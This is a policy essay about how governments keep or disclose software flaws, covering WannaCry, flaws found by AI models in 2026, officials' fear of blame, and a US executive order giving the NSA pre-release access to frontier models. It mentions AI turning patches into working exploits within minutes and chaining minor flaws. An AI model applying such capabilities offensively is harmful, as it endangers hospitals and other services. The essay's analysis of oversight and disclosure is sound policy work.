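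WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, and estimates of the damage run to billions of dollars. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services. The National Audit Office, which checks British government spending, estimated that the National Health Service cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million. The worm would have done more harm if Marcus Hutchins hadn't found a way to stop it on the first day. In June another destructive program, NotPetya, spread partly by using the same exploit. The security company Flashpoint (2017) named both among the year's most memorable attacks.

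The American and British governments blamed North Korea, and in 2018 the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, who has never stood trial. North Korea denied involvement. If the attribution is right, North Korea's hackers bear most of the blame, because they chose to release a worm they couldn't control.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft of the exploit to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military, and criticised governments for stockpiling flaws. Tom Bossert, Trump's homeland security adviser, replied that the NSA had not built a tool for holding data to ransom. It was true that the NSA had not built WannaCry, but Bossert's reply did not address Smith's complaint about the exploit inside it. Officials have not publicly said whether the equities board ever reviewed the flaw.

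Microsoft had sold the flawed software. It stopped routine support for Windows XP in 2014 and gave all XP users a patch only after the attack began. But most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had patched in March. The audit office found that the English health service could have prevented the attack with basic security. The health service's digital agency had told local organisations to install the patch. Some hospitals had a reasonable excuse, because scanners and other medical equipment can depend on old versions of Windows that staff can't simply update.

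If the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, most computers would probably have had the fix long before anyone stole the exploit, so the NSA's secrecy made the attack much bigger. But the worm would still have found victims, because many owners were slow to patch. When it struck, hundreds of thousands of machines lacked a patch that had been free for two months.

The White House published its charter six months after WannaCry. According to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), experts had been demanding more openness since the Shadow Brokers' leak. The charter made the choice easier to understand but left the board's decisions secret.

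### Keep a few or disclose nearly all?

The best argument for keeping some flaws is that the most important foreign targets are well defended. A foreign intelligence service that installs every patch is hard to hack with a known flaw. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Rob Joyce, the White House official who released the charter, on the need to act against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Police also use hacking tools when encryption keeps them out of a suspect's phone.

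If an agency discloses a flaw, rivals won't disclose theirs in return. Since 2021 China has required makers of software and hardware to report new flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours. Disclosure may not protect many people either. In the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC saw in the autumn of 2026, the attackers mostly used old weaknesses, so the victims would have gained little if an intelligence agency had disclosed a zero-day.

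People who want the agencies to disclose nearly all flaws point out that Americans and their adversaries use the same software. An agency that keeps a Windows flaw secret gets the intelligence, but hospitals and companies that never agreed to the risk can be attacked if someone else finds or steals it. They can't protect themselves properly because they don't know the flaw exists. The leak of EternalBlue suggests that even the NSA can't be sure of keeping such a flaw secret.

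The two sides could settle part of this disagreement by measuring how often other people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, covered more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phones and other software, and estimated that people independently rediscover 15 to 20% within a year.

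If an agency keeps a flaw for five years and these rates stay constant, the chance that someone else finds it is about 25% using RAND's figure (1 − 0.943^5), 56% at 15% a year, and 67% at 20%. RAND's figure is probably more accurate for the flaws spies keep, because its data came from working exploits rather than ordinary bug reports. But it leaves out theft, which is how EternalBlue became public.

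On this evidence, keeping a flaw for a short time can be reasonable if few Americans use the product and the flaw yields unusually good intelligence. The case for keeping the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited for five years looks weak, because almost every large American organisation used Windows. But both studies predate models like Mythos, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for the flaws that AI finds.

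### What changes when a model finds thousands?

Participants in Project Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. At Microsoft in April, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, a program that offices use to share documents, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*. Those 231 flaws are nearly six times as many as the American government disclosed in all of 2023.

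Microsoft doesn't need the equities board's permission to fix its own software, so these flaws didn't overwhelm the process. Agencies could overload it if they search for flaws with the same models. If the NSA submitted 1,000 a month, staff at ten agencies would have five business days to decide whether to object to each one. Most would never reach the board, which hears only disputes. If all of them did, spending five minutes on each would make every monthly meeting last 83 hours. There are no public figures on how many flaws agencies submitted in 2026, so it isn't clear that the process is overloaded yet.

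A simple remedy would be to disclose flaws in bulk and review only those that an agency asks to keep, since an agency has no use for most of what a model finds. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at CISA, said in October that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Bloomberg Opinion cites Google's finding that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws found in the first half of the year.

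But it is hard to tell in advance which flaws matter. Gazlay also said his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only crash a program, into one that let an attacker run code. Officials could disclose a flaw that would have been useful to them, which is tolerable, but they could also keep one that looks harmless and that someone else later combines with other flaws in an attack. The review should therefore at least consider how flaws combine.

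Bulk disclosure would also give software makers more reports than they can handle. ProPublica describes a meeting in May at which a Microsoft manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to close the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026), a June commentary from the security company Xint in Federal News Network, claimed that makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. Xint sells tools for finding flaws, and by then makers had had only about two months to patch them. Still, the public gains much less from disclosure if the maker takes a year to fix the flaw.

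Trump's June order created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. It checks reports, removes duplicates and passes flaws to software makers through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gazlay said it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises overblown but expected some help with deciding what to patch first. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber official, calls for a broader, coordinated national and international effort and for investment in automated repair in the abstract of her June article, which RedGem reposted.

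### Can anyone keep a flaw secret from a rival's model?

Two people who give similar models the same program may well find the same flaw. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw in an online shop in April and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* also describes a Linux flaw whose discoverer had agreed with software distributors to keep it quiet for five days. Other people independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours.

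These cases show that rediscovery can now be very fast, but not how often it happens. A flaw that lets customers pay nothing in an online shop is much easier to find than one the NSA would want. Xint's evidence is mixed. Its team reproduced some of the flaws Mythos had found, which shows that another team could find them, at least once it knew where to look. But it also found 12 flaws in the same programs that Mythos had missed.

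How quickly rivals catch up matters more than any one case. Microsoft's engineers treated 31 May as the day the rest of the world would have a comparable model. If AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag is right, they were too pessimistic about open-weight models, but that lag is still shorter than the year between the board's reviews of a flaw it has kept. If an agency found a flaw with a frontier model in January, anyone with a good open model could find it by August, five months before the next review. A review every month or two would make more sense for flaws that AI found.

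Disclosure has also become riskier now that AI helps attackers work backwards from a patch. Anand used a model to turn a patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. WannaCry's victims had two months to install the patch they needed. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects that widespread flaws may again drive incidents, as in 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm crippled much of the internet. This risk is a reason to prepare patches carefully and install them quickly, but a poor reason for secrecy, since a rival who has already found the flaw doesn't need the patch. Written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), apparently from Google, anticipated that attackers were already using other zero-days developed with AI.

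The long-term effect depends, as it does for defenders like Mozilla, on whether the supply of flaws is limited. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that software makers could use AI to find and fix so many flaws that governments run short of exploits. Spies would then value each remaining flaw more and fight harder to keep it, but fixing it would also protect people more. If the supply is practically unlimited, an agency loses little by disclosing a flaw, but disclosure also protects people less. These effects don't settle the argument for either side, although an agency that can easily find a replacement has no good excuse for leaving hospitals exposed.

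### Early access and early knowledge

A government that gets a model before the public could be the first to know about the software flaws the model finds. The voluntary tests under the June order can give the government a lead of up to 30 days over a developer's other partners (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The NSA has a key role in the tests, and one of its senior officials wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

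The equities process would apply to new flaws that the NSA found during these tests, unless an exception covered them. But the charter's deadlines for a disputed flaw add up to 20 business days, or about four weeks, plus any wait for the monthly board. So the agency could follow every rule and still know about a flaw for almost the whole period before other partners got the model. Whether it uses that time to attack anyone is unknown. Testers may spend the month measuring a model's abilities on practice systems, which would reveal few new flaws in real software.

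Gold Eagle raises a similar suspicion, because companies send it unpatched flaws. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes the order as instructing the Treasury to form the clearinghouse with several officials, including the defence secretary acting through the NSA's director. There is no public evidence that the NSA has taken a flaw from Gold Eagle for its own operations. The NSA can also help defenders, as it did in August when it warned about flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use.

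Companies join Gold Eagle voluntarily, though, and some may hold back reports if they think the NSA will exploit a flaw while they are still patching it. The government could reduce that fear by promising that no agency will use a flaw it learned about through the clearinghouse, and by letting an independent inspector check that agencies comply.

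## Why would officials expect to be blamed, and do voters punish them?

If hackers shut down hospitals through a flaw that the NSA had kept secret, or with a model that the White House had tested, officials would have to explain why they hadn't prevented it. They would expect blame because people react more strongly to losses than to gains, and because many experts had publicly warned of such an attack. It is less clear whether voters would punish them. After floods and storms, presidents tend to gain or lose at most a percentage point in the affected counties, and studies have produced mixed evidence on whether cyberattacks reduce people's confidence in their government at all.

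### The theory of blame avoidance

Blame avoidance means choosing policies or words to escape blame for a bad outcome, rather than to prevent the outcome. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", which makes them more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. By this reasoning, voters are more likely to blame the energy secretary for a four-day blackout than to give credit for four years of reliable power.

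According to Weaver, politicians try to avoid blame by keeping awkward issues off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the decision to someone else, or switching to the popular side. They can do some of this after a disaster, but if they see one coming, they can also act beforehand to reduce their share of the blame. The White House could still do so in May 2026, since nobody had yet suffered a devastating AI-enabled attack.

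The political scientist Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game*, groups these methods into three strategies, and cybersecurity offers examples of each:

- Presentational strategies try to change what people think happened. Tom Bossert's reply to Microsoft after WannaCry, for example, drew attention away from the stolen NSA exploit.
- Agency strategies settle in advance who is formally responsible. Because local health organisations in England had to install patches themselves, ministers could point to their failures after WannaCry.
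- Policy strategies favour whichever policy carries the least risk of blame. A government might publish security advice for water companies instead of inspecting them, because then nobody can accuse it of approving a plant that hackers later shut down.

None of these choices proves a bad motive. For example, it may be sensible to leave patching to hospitals because they know their own equipment. An LSE review of Hood's book notes that he is careful not to explain everything by blame, since politicians and senior managers also want credit.

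Deflecting blame can also backfire. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, tested people's reactions to both stylised and real crises and found that people thought more highly of leaders who accepted responsibility than of those who pushed it onto others, although avoiding the crisis would have served leaders better still. This suggests that politicians overrate scapegoating, but experiments are short, while a real scandal can last for months and opponents will keep quoting an admission of responsibility.

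### How voters react to floods and storms

The best evidence on whether voters punish officials comes from natural disasters. Disasters hit some counties and not others more or less at random, and few people think the president caused them, so researchers can separate how voters react to the damage from how they react to the government's response.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied more than 3,100 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county's vote with federal spending there in the three years before the election, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for the national result each year, so their estimates depend on changes within a county.

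Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 a person in a county raised the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and on average the government spent about $27,000 on relief for each extra vote. Spending on preparedness gained no measurable support, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over time. The $15 figure is an average for past projects, so new projects might prevent less if the government has already funded the most urgent ones. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

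Voters seem to respond more to who receives the money than to a project's timing or size. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as grants to local governments for clearing debris, did not. A president who pays for a flood barrier has often left office by the time it proves useful, but delay alone doesn't seem to explain why voters ignore such spending, because they also ignored projects that began and ended within a single term. Large projects earned no more support than small ones.

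Cyber defence is an extreme case of spending for shared purposes. If the government helps a waterworks replace its passwords, everyone in town is safer, but nobody receives a cheque or notices the change. An administration that cuts its civilian cyber agency, as this one did, may therefore lose few votes until an attack causes damage.

Voters may have better reasons than the word "myopic" implies. They can see relief arrive, but they can't easily tell whether a prevention project is worth the money. Some may also value prevention more than their votes suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on research published in 2022, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be right if people like preparedness when they hear about it but rarely hear about it. In that case, a government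 could win some credit by publicising its cyber defences, as long as it didn't reveal the gaps to attackers.

In *Make It Rain* (2011), Gasper and Reeves examined a decision that is easier for voters to follow. When a storm hits, the governor asks for a federal disaster declaration, which clears the way for aid, and only the president can grant or refuse the request. They used county votes between 1970 and 2006, along with damage and declarations in the six months before each election. The table shows their estimates, and its last row applies their formula to a county of 10,000 people.

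| Event before the election | Governor's vote | President's vote |
|---|---|---|
| President grants a declaration | +4.0 points | +0.5 points |
| President refuses one | +2.7 points | −0.9 points |
| Weather damage of $20,000 | −1.3 points | −0.25 points |

When the president refused a governor's request for help, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. No money had arrived, so direct payments can't fully explain how people voted. Voters also seem to react to a decision when they can tell who made it. The study uses county totals, so it doesn't show what individual voters knew. Local newspapers and rival politicians may have told them whom to blame.

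Researchers disagree about whether voters also punish presidents for the damage itself. Gasper and Reeves found a small penalty, while Healy and Malhotra found no significant one. *Disasters and Elections* calls the whole literature contradictory. Some researchers even claim that New Jersey voters punished President Wilson's party for shark attacks in 1916.

For presidents, all these effects are small. Losing a point in some counties can decide a close election, but it doesn't explain why a White House would be terrified of a cyberattack. But a devastating attack might lose a president far more votes than a typical storm does. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is a closer comparison. Gasper and Reeves note that President Bush's response to Katrina contributed to his falling popularity, one of the reasons his party lost the House of Representatives the following year.

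### Whom people blamed for Katrina

Malhotra and Kuo (2008), in *Attributing Blame*, asked Americans to rank seven public officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Respondents saw the officials' parties, their job titles, or both. Party labels led people to blame officials from the other party, while job titles led to more principled judgements because people could consider what each official was responsible for. *Assigning Blame*, published by the terrorism research consortium START, records that the survey questioned 397 adults across the country in May 2006, about nine months after the hurricane.

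The sample was small, particularly once the researchers had divided it between versions of the survey. Ranking officials also forces people to blame someone, so it measures how they divide blame, not how much they feel overall. The result is still relevant to a cyberattack because most people know the president's party, but far fewer know what the national cyber director does or which networks the NSA protects. Many would therefore judge by party, with the president's supporters excusing him and his opponents blaming him whatever he had done. This limits how many votes he could lose and weakens his incentive to prepare.

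### Do cyberattacks reduce confidence in government?

Few cyberattacks cause visible damage in one place, so researchers can't easily compare them with local election results as they do with floods. They ask people about their confidence in the government instead.

In 2022, the political scientists Ryan Shandler and Miguel Alberto Gomez published a study of a real attack. In September 2020, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until somebody pays, hit the university hospital in Düsseldorf and disabled 30 servers. The hospital had to send a 78-year-old patient who needed emergency surgery to another hospital 30 kilometres away, and the patient died soon afterwards. A few weeks later, Shandler and Gomez surveyed 707 residents of the surrounding state. To find out who knew about the attack, they asked people to pick the real event from a list that included three invented ones. They then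 compared those who knew with similar people who didn't.

Those who knew were less confident that the government could prevent future cyberattacks, by 0.2 points on a 1-to-6 scale. The uncertainty range runs from almost no difference to nearly 0.4 points. They also reported more anger and dread. Confidence in the government tended to be higher among angrier people and lower among those who felt more dread.

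Shandler and Gomez's figures give little support for their conclusion that dread outweighed anger and pulled confidence down. They estimate that knowing about the attack raised confidence by 0.067 points through anger and lowered it by 0.061 through dread. These effects almost cancel out, so something else must explain the 0.2-point drop. Perhaps people concluded that the authorities couldn't protect a hospital. Or perhaps people who follow this sort of news already trusted the government less, which the researchers couldn't rule out because they didn't randomly assign who heard about the attack.

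*Trust at Risk*, by Gomez and Shandler, apparently uses the same 707 responses, so it is not independent confirmation. They argue that distance should matter less after a cyberattack than after a bombing, because a cyberattack has no physical centre. If so, an attack on one hospital could worry people on the other side of the country.

A three-country experiment reported in *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* (2024) points in the other direction. Participants who saw simulated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure did not lose trust in the government's ability to protect them, and in the United States their trust rose because the attacks made them angry. This resembles the "rally round the flag" effect, in which people put aside their differences and support their leaders after a foreign attack.

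An experiment gives stronger evidence of cause because the researchers choose who sees the attack. But participants know that the simulation will end in a few minutes and that their own water still works, whereas the German survey dealt with a real attack and real fear. Neither study measured voting intentions or involved anything close to a devastating attack. I expect a short rally in public support if officials quickly blame a foreign government, and a loss of confidence if power stays off for a week while nobody can say who was responsible.

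Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, questioned the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. They found that people interpreted the attack in line with what they already believed, so prior fears affected how threatening it seemed. In 2026, AI companies, security agencies and the press have spent months telling people to expect something terrible, so even a modest outage could now cause more alarm than it deserves.

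Better information may help. In the Düsseldorf survey, the people who knew most about the attack felt less dread. Shandler argues in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that authorities should be more open, because what people imagine is much worse than the reality. This is good advice, but officials have little to disclose until they know what happened.

In a later opinion piece, *Cyber attacks erode confidence in voting tech*, Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025) warn that cyberattacks weaken citizens' confidence in democratic institutions, and they urge elected officials to treat trust as a national asset. This warning, taken generally, goes further than the survey evidence, which is mixed even for attacks on infrastructure. It is more plausible for elections, because the losing side has to believe the count.

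### The 2015 breach of personnel records

Officials can lose their jobs over a breach, which gives them a more direct reason to fear blame than opinion surveys do. In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, disclosed that hackers had stolen data on about 4.2 million current and former staff. On 9 July it announced that a related breach had exposed background checks on 21.5 million people. The forms for these checks cover relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, all valuable information to a foreign spy. Katherine Archuleta, the agency's director, resigned the next day.

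The agency's inspector general had criticised its security for years. In November 2014 he recommended that it consider shutting down systems that lacked a valid security authorisation, but Archuleta kept them running. After the breach, members of both parties in Congress demanded that she go. She replied that the agency had discovered the intrusion thanks to security improvements made under her leadership. If she was right, a less diligent director might have kept the job longer because the breach would have gone unnoticed.

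Voters had little to do with Archuleta's resignation. President Obama could not run again, and the breach did not become a major issue in the 2016 election. The pressure came from Congress, the press and an inspector who had given warnings in writing. The director of national intelligence called China the leading suspect, but Archuleta still lost her job because critics in Washington focused on why the agency had protected the records so poorly.

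The breach happened long before frontier models, and it was not devastating in the sense used here because it interrupted no essential service. That makes it a better guide to what officials fear, because if a theft of records could end a director's career, those responsible for cyber defence have good reason to worry about a blackout, even if the president's party would lose few votes.

### What sets cyberattacks apart

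Establishing who carried out a cyberattack, known as attribution, can take months, whereas everyone knows within hours that a hurricane has struck. German officials did not publicly blame Russian hackers for the Düsseldorf attack until several months after it was over. AI's role can be even harder to establish if the attacker left no logs.

The delay may hurt officials at first, because people have no foreign enemy to be angry with and the government is the most obvious target. It may also help them later, since the public has often lost interest by the time investigators finish. Even an official finding may not settle the argument. In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2022) think it plausible that political factors complicate how Americans judge claims about who was behind an attack. The Katrina survey suggests that many people would look first at which party was making the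 claim.

After an attack on a private hospital, federal officials can fairly say that they couldn't have installed the patch themselves. But people tend to hold the government ultimately responsible for protecting essential services, whoever owns them. If the attackers used an AI model, officials can also blame the company that developed it. That excuse is much less convincing if officials tested the model before its release, and weaker still if they approved it.

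Warnings also make it hard for officials to claim they were surprised, and by November 2026 Vance and the head of Britain's NCSC, among others, had issued them. A warning shifts blame from the person who gives it to the person who receives it, as Archuleta found. So agencies have a reason to warn about everything, and their superiors may prefer to hear bad news in conversation instead of in writing. But if warnings become constant, officials can reply that they were never told where or when the attack would come.

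### How blame could favour a weak review

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how fear of blame can lead officials to choose a policy that does little to prevent an attack. Suppose officials can leave new AI models alone, review them without the power to block their release, or review them with that power. The chance of a devastating attack is 20% with no review and 18% with either kind of review.

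If an attack happens and there was no review, blame does the officials 100 units of harm. The harm falls to 60 if they could review the model but not veto its release, because they can say that they tested it and had no power to stop it. It rises to 120 if they had a veto, because they personally allowed the release. Anger from the AI industry does them some harm whether or not an attack happens.

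| Policy | Risk of attack | Blame after an attack | Industry anger | Expected cost to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20% | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Review without veto | 18% | 60 | 2 | 12.8 |
| Review with veto | 18% | 120 | 15 | 36.6 |

An official's expected loss is the risk multiplied by the blame, plus the industry's anger. For a review without a veto, for example, it is 0.18 × 60 + 2 = 12.8. Officials who care only about themselves would choose this policy because it reduces the blame. The slightly lower risk would not be enough on its own, because if blame stayed at 100, the expected loss from the review would be 0.18 × 100 + 2 = 20, the same as from doing nothing.

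If the veto instead cut the risk to 8%, the public would be far safer, but officials would still face an expected penalty of 24.6 (0.08 × 120 + 15), nearly twice that of the weak review. Even if the veto prevented every attack, officials would face a penalty of 15 from industry anger, so they would still prefer the weak review.

This result depends on the assumptions. If blame after a veto were only 60 and industry anger only 5, officials' expected penalty from a veto that cut the risk to 8% would be 9.8, making the veto their best choice. The assumption that voters punish decisions an official is clearly responsible for has some support, since presidents in Gasper and Reeves' study lost votes by refusing aid. But Miller and Reeves' experiments suggest that an official who admitted approving the wrong model might suffer less than one who made excuses.

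Most officials also care about the people an attack would hurt. Suppose they count that harm as a further loss of 200 units per attack. Their expected loss is then 60 units if they do nothing, 48.8 with the weak review and 40.6 with the effective veto, so they would choose the veto. But if the veto left the risk at 18%, their expected loss would be 72.6, making it the worst choice. A conscientious official who doubts that vetoes work would therefore choose the same weak review as a cynical one, which makes it hard to infer a motive from the choice alone.

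### Fear of blame as accountability

Democracy is supposed to make officials think about blame, which is a good reply to the complaint that they think about it too much. Political accountability means that officials must explain what happened and may lose votes, lose their jobs or face an inquiry. An official who feared none of this would have less reason to spend money on patches that voters will never notice. Hood also argues that blame can be useful, because it can help establish who is responsible.

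The 2015 breach offers some evidence for this view. That June, the White House gave agencies 30 days to fix their most urgent weaknesses. By the end of July, the share of civilian agencies' users who logged in with strong authentication, such as a smart card and a PIN, had risen from 42% to 72%. Agencies could have done this earlier, but they seem to have acted because the breach embarrassed them, after years of audits had failed to persuade them.

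But fear of blame improves security only if blame falls on people who made bad decisions. If it falls on whoever made a visible decision, officials learn to avoid visible decisions. Voters can't do much about this because they rarely see prevention. An independent inspector can help by publishing recommendations before an attack and recording which officials ignored them. In the fictitious example, such a record would raise the blame for doing nothing above 100 and lower the blame for a careful veto below 120, so protecting the public would bring officials less blame.

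## What did Washington do, and which motive does each step fit?

Between April and October 2026, the Trump administration warned companies about AI-enabled hacking, arranged to test new models, barred foreigners from using two models for nearly three weeks, and gave the country's intelligence chief a new AI task force. Only the restriction on foreigners bound an AI company. The aim of preventing attacks explains most of these steps well, but the security agencies' wish for access better explains why the NSA leads the review of new models. The secrecy around that review suits officials who want to limit blame, but Trump also took positions that would expose him to heavy blame after an attack.

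### How to tell the motives apart

One step can serve several purposes, so the details of a policy reveal more about the motive behind it than its existence does. A month of tests at the NSA, for example, might lead to a patch, give the agency's hackers a new tool and let the White House say that it had checked the model.

| If officials mainly wanted to | They would probably | It would count against this motive if they |
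|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | Pay for defenders, equip hospitals and utilities, and act on test results | Cut defenders' staff, or ran tests that never changed a release |
| Gain access for the security agencies | Put the NSA in charge, ask for models early and secure the right to use them | Limited the agencies to testing, or cost them access |
| Limit blame | Announce visible steps, leave decisions to companies and hide awkward results | Took unpopular decisions in their own name, or published failures |

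The best evidence of officials' motives isn't public. It would include the terms on which the NSA receives models, a record of what testers found and what the developer then changed, and officials' messages about how an attack would affect voters. Without it, the choice of a voluntary review is weak evidence either way, since sincere and self-interested officials could both prefer one.

The timing of a step is some evidence of its motive. Officials who fear blame tend to act when a danger reaches the news, while those who fear the danger itself may act earlier. But officials in the second group also act when the news breaks if they have only just learned of the threat, so a quick reaction to Mythos fits either motive.

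### The cuts at CISA

In the year before Mythos, the administration cut funding and staff at CISA, the civilian cyber agency, and proposed more cuts for the following year. Axios also reports that its nominee to run the agency had been waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation. The cuts left CISA with fewer people to advise operators such as waterworks.

The cuts are hard to reconcile with a strong wish to prevent cyberattacks. They also did nothing to improve the intelligence agencies' access to models. They make sense as a way to avoid blame only for someone who thinks an attack is unlikely, because opponents would cite them after a disaster. They most likely came from a general wish for smaller government and had nothing to do with frontier models.

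Officials' actions after April are therefore a fairer test of their motives. They could have restored CISA's budget, but they gave the lead to the White House's cyber director and convened industry leaders. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios that such meetings are "usually a huge waste of time" unless agencies turn them into policy and talk to the people who run the equipment. Owners of cargo ships and cell towers need that follow-up because their equipment needs more than a routine software update.

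### The calls and meetings of April

According to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call a week before Anthropic released Mythos. They asked the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies how secure AI models were and how to respond to cyberattacks. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* may describe a second call. It places the call after Mythos had shown what it could do, lists Elon Musk among the participants, and quotes Vance saying, "We all need to work together on this."

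If CNBC's date is right, the call came before the announcement, so it can't have been a response to public alarm. That makes it good evidence that Vance feared the attacks themselves. His tone had also changed since early 2025, when, according to Axios, he dismissed worries about AI safety as "hand-wringing" in a speech in Paris.

On 7 April Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of big banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems. Powell ran an independent central bank, so he had little reason to worry about the president's party losing votes.

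Neither meeting obliged anyone to do anything. Both best fit the motive of preventing harm, because they were private and the attendees could act on the warning. Officials may also have been glad that they could later say they had warned everyone, but a public speech would have served that purpose better.

### CAISI's testing agreements

On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before public release and continue its research afterwards. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

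Developers often give CAISI models with weaker safeguards or none, so its testers can measure what the models can do, including things they would normally refuse. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests on classified systems.

The announcement came a day after the New York Times story but probably wasn't a response to bad press. Three companies can't have negotiated agreements overnight, and the Trump administration was expanding a programme that had begun under Biden. MeriTalk notes that the new agreements build on ones with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to match the administration's priorities.

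The agreements are voluntary, and the announcement mentions no power to stop a release. They fit the motive of preventing harm quite well, since CAISI doesn't carry out cyberattacks and wants developers to improve their products. The classified tests also let the security agencies see new models. Evidence that developers fixed specific flaws because of CAISI's work would make the case for prevention as the motive much stronger.

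### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off, saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. An early draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

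The final order cut the 90 days to 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls this the most significant change and a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes Sacks calling the shorter period "a game changer", because companies could complete the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. He added that the 30 days included weekends, and that the review was for models with a big jump in hacking ability, not for every new version.

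The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 requires the NSA and other agencies to develop a threshold and a classified set of tests for models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision while still developing a model.

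For example, a company that wants to give a covered model to 50 banks on 1 October can let the government use it from 1 September, on agreed terms about confidentiality and use. It can then work with officials to choose which banks and utilities get early access. The government gets at most 30 days with the model before its release to these "trusted partners", which may come well before the public release. The company can also refuse to take part.

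If government testers found on 29 September that the model could shut down hospitals, they would have to persuade the company to wait. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises this as a prohibition, which is slightly too strong. The clause gives officials no new power to block a release, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

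### Who runs the review?

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the review. They consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and, through NIST, the Commerce Department. The order doesn't mention CAISI, though a month earlier NIST had called it the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. The most important decision moved from civilian testers to the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks.

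This is the best evidence in the order that officials wanted access. DiMolfetta attributes the remark about wanting "all" models to the NSA's deputy director, so someone near the top of the agency had that ambition. An innocent explanation is that the NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does and already has classified computers. The agreed terms of use could settle the matter. If the NSA may only test a model and must then delete it, the order is mainly about safety, but if the agency can keep a copy for its operations, the order is partly about access.

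### The order's defensive provisions

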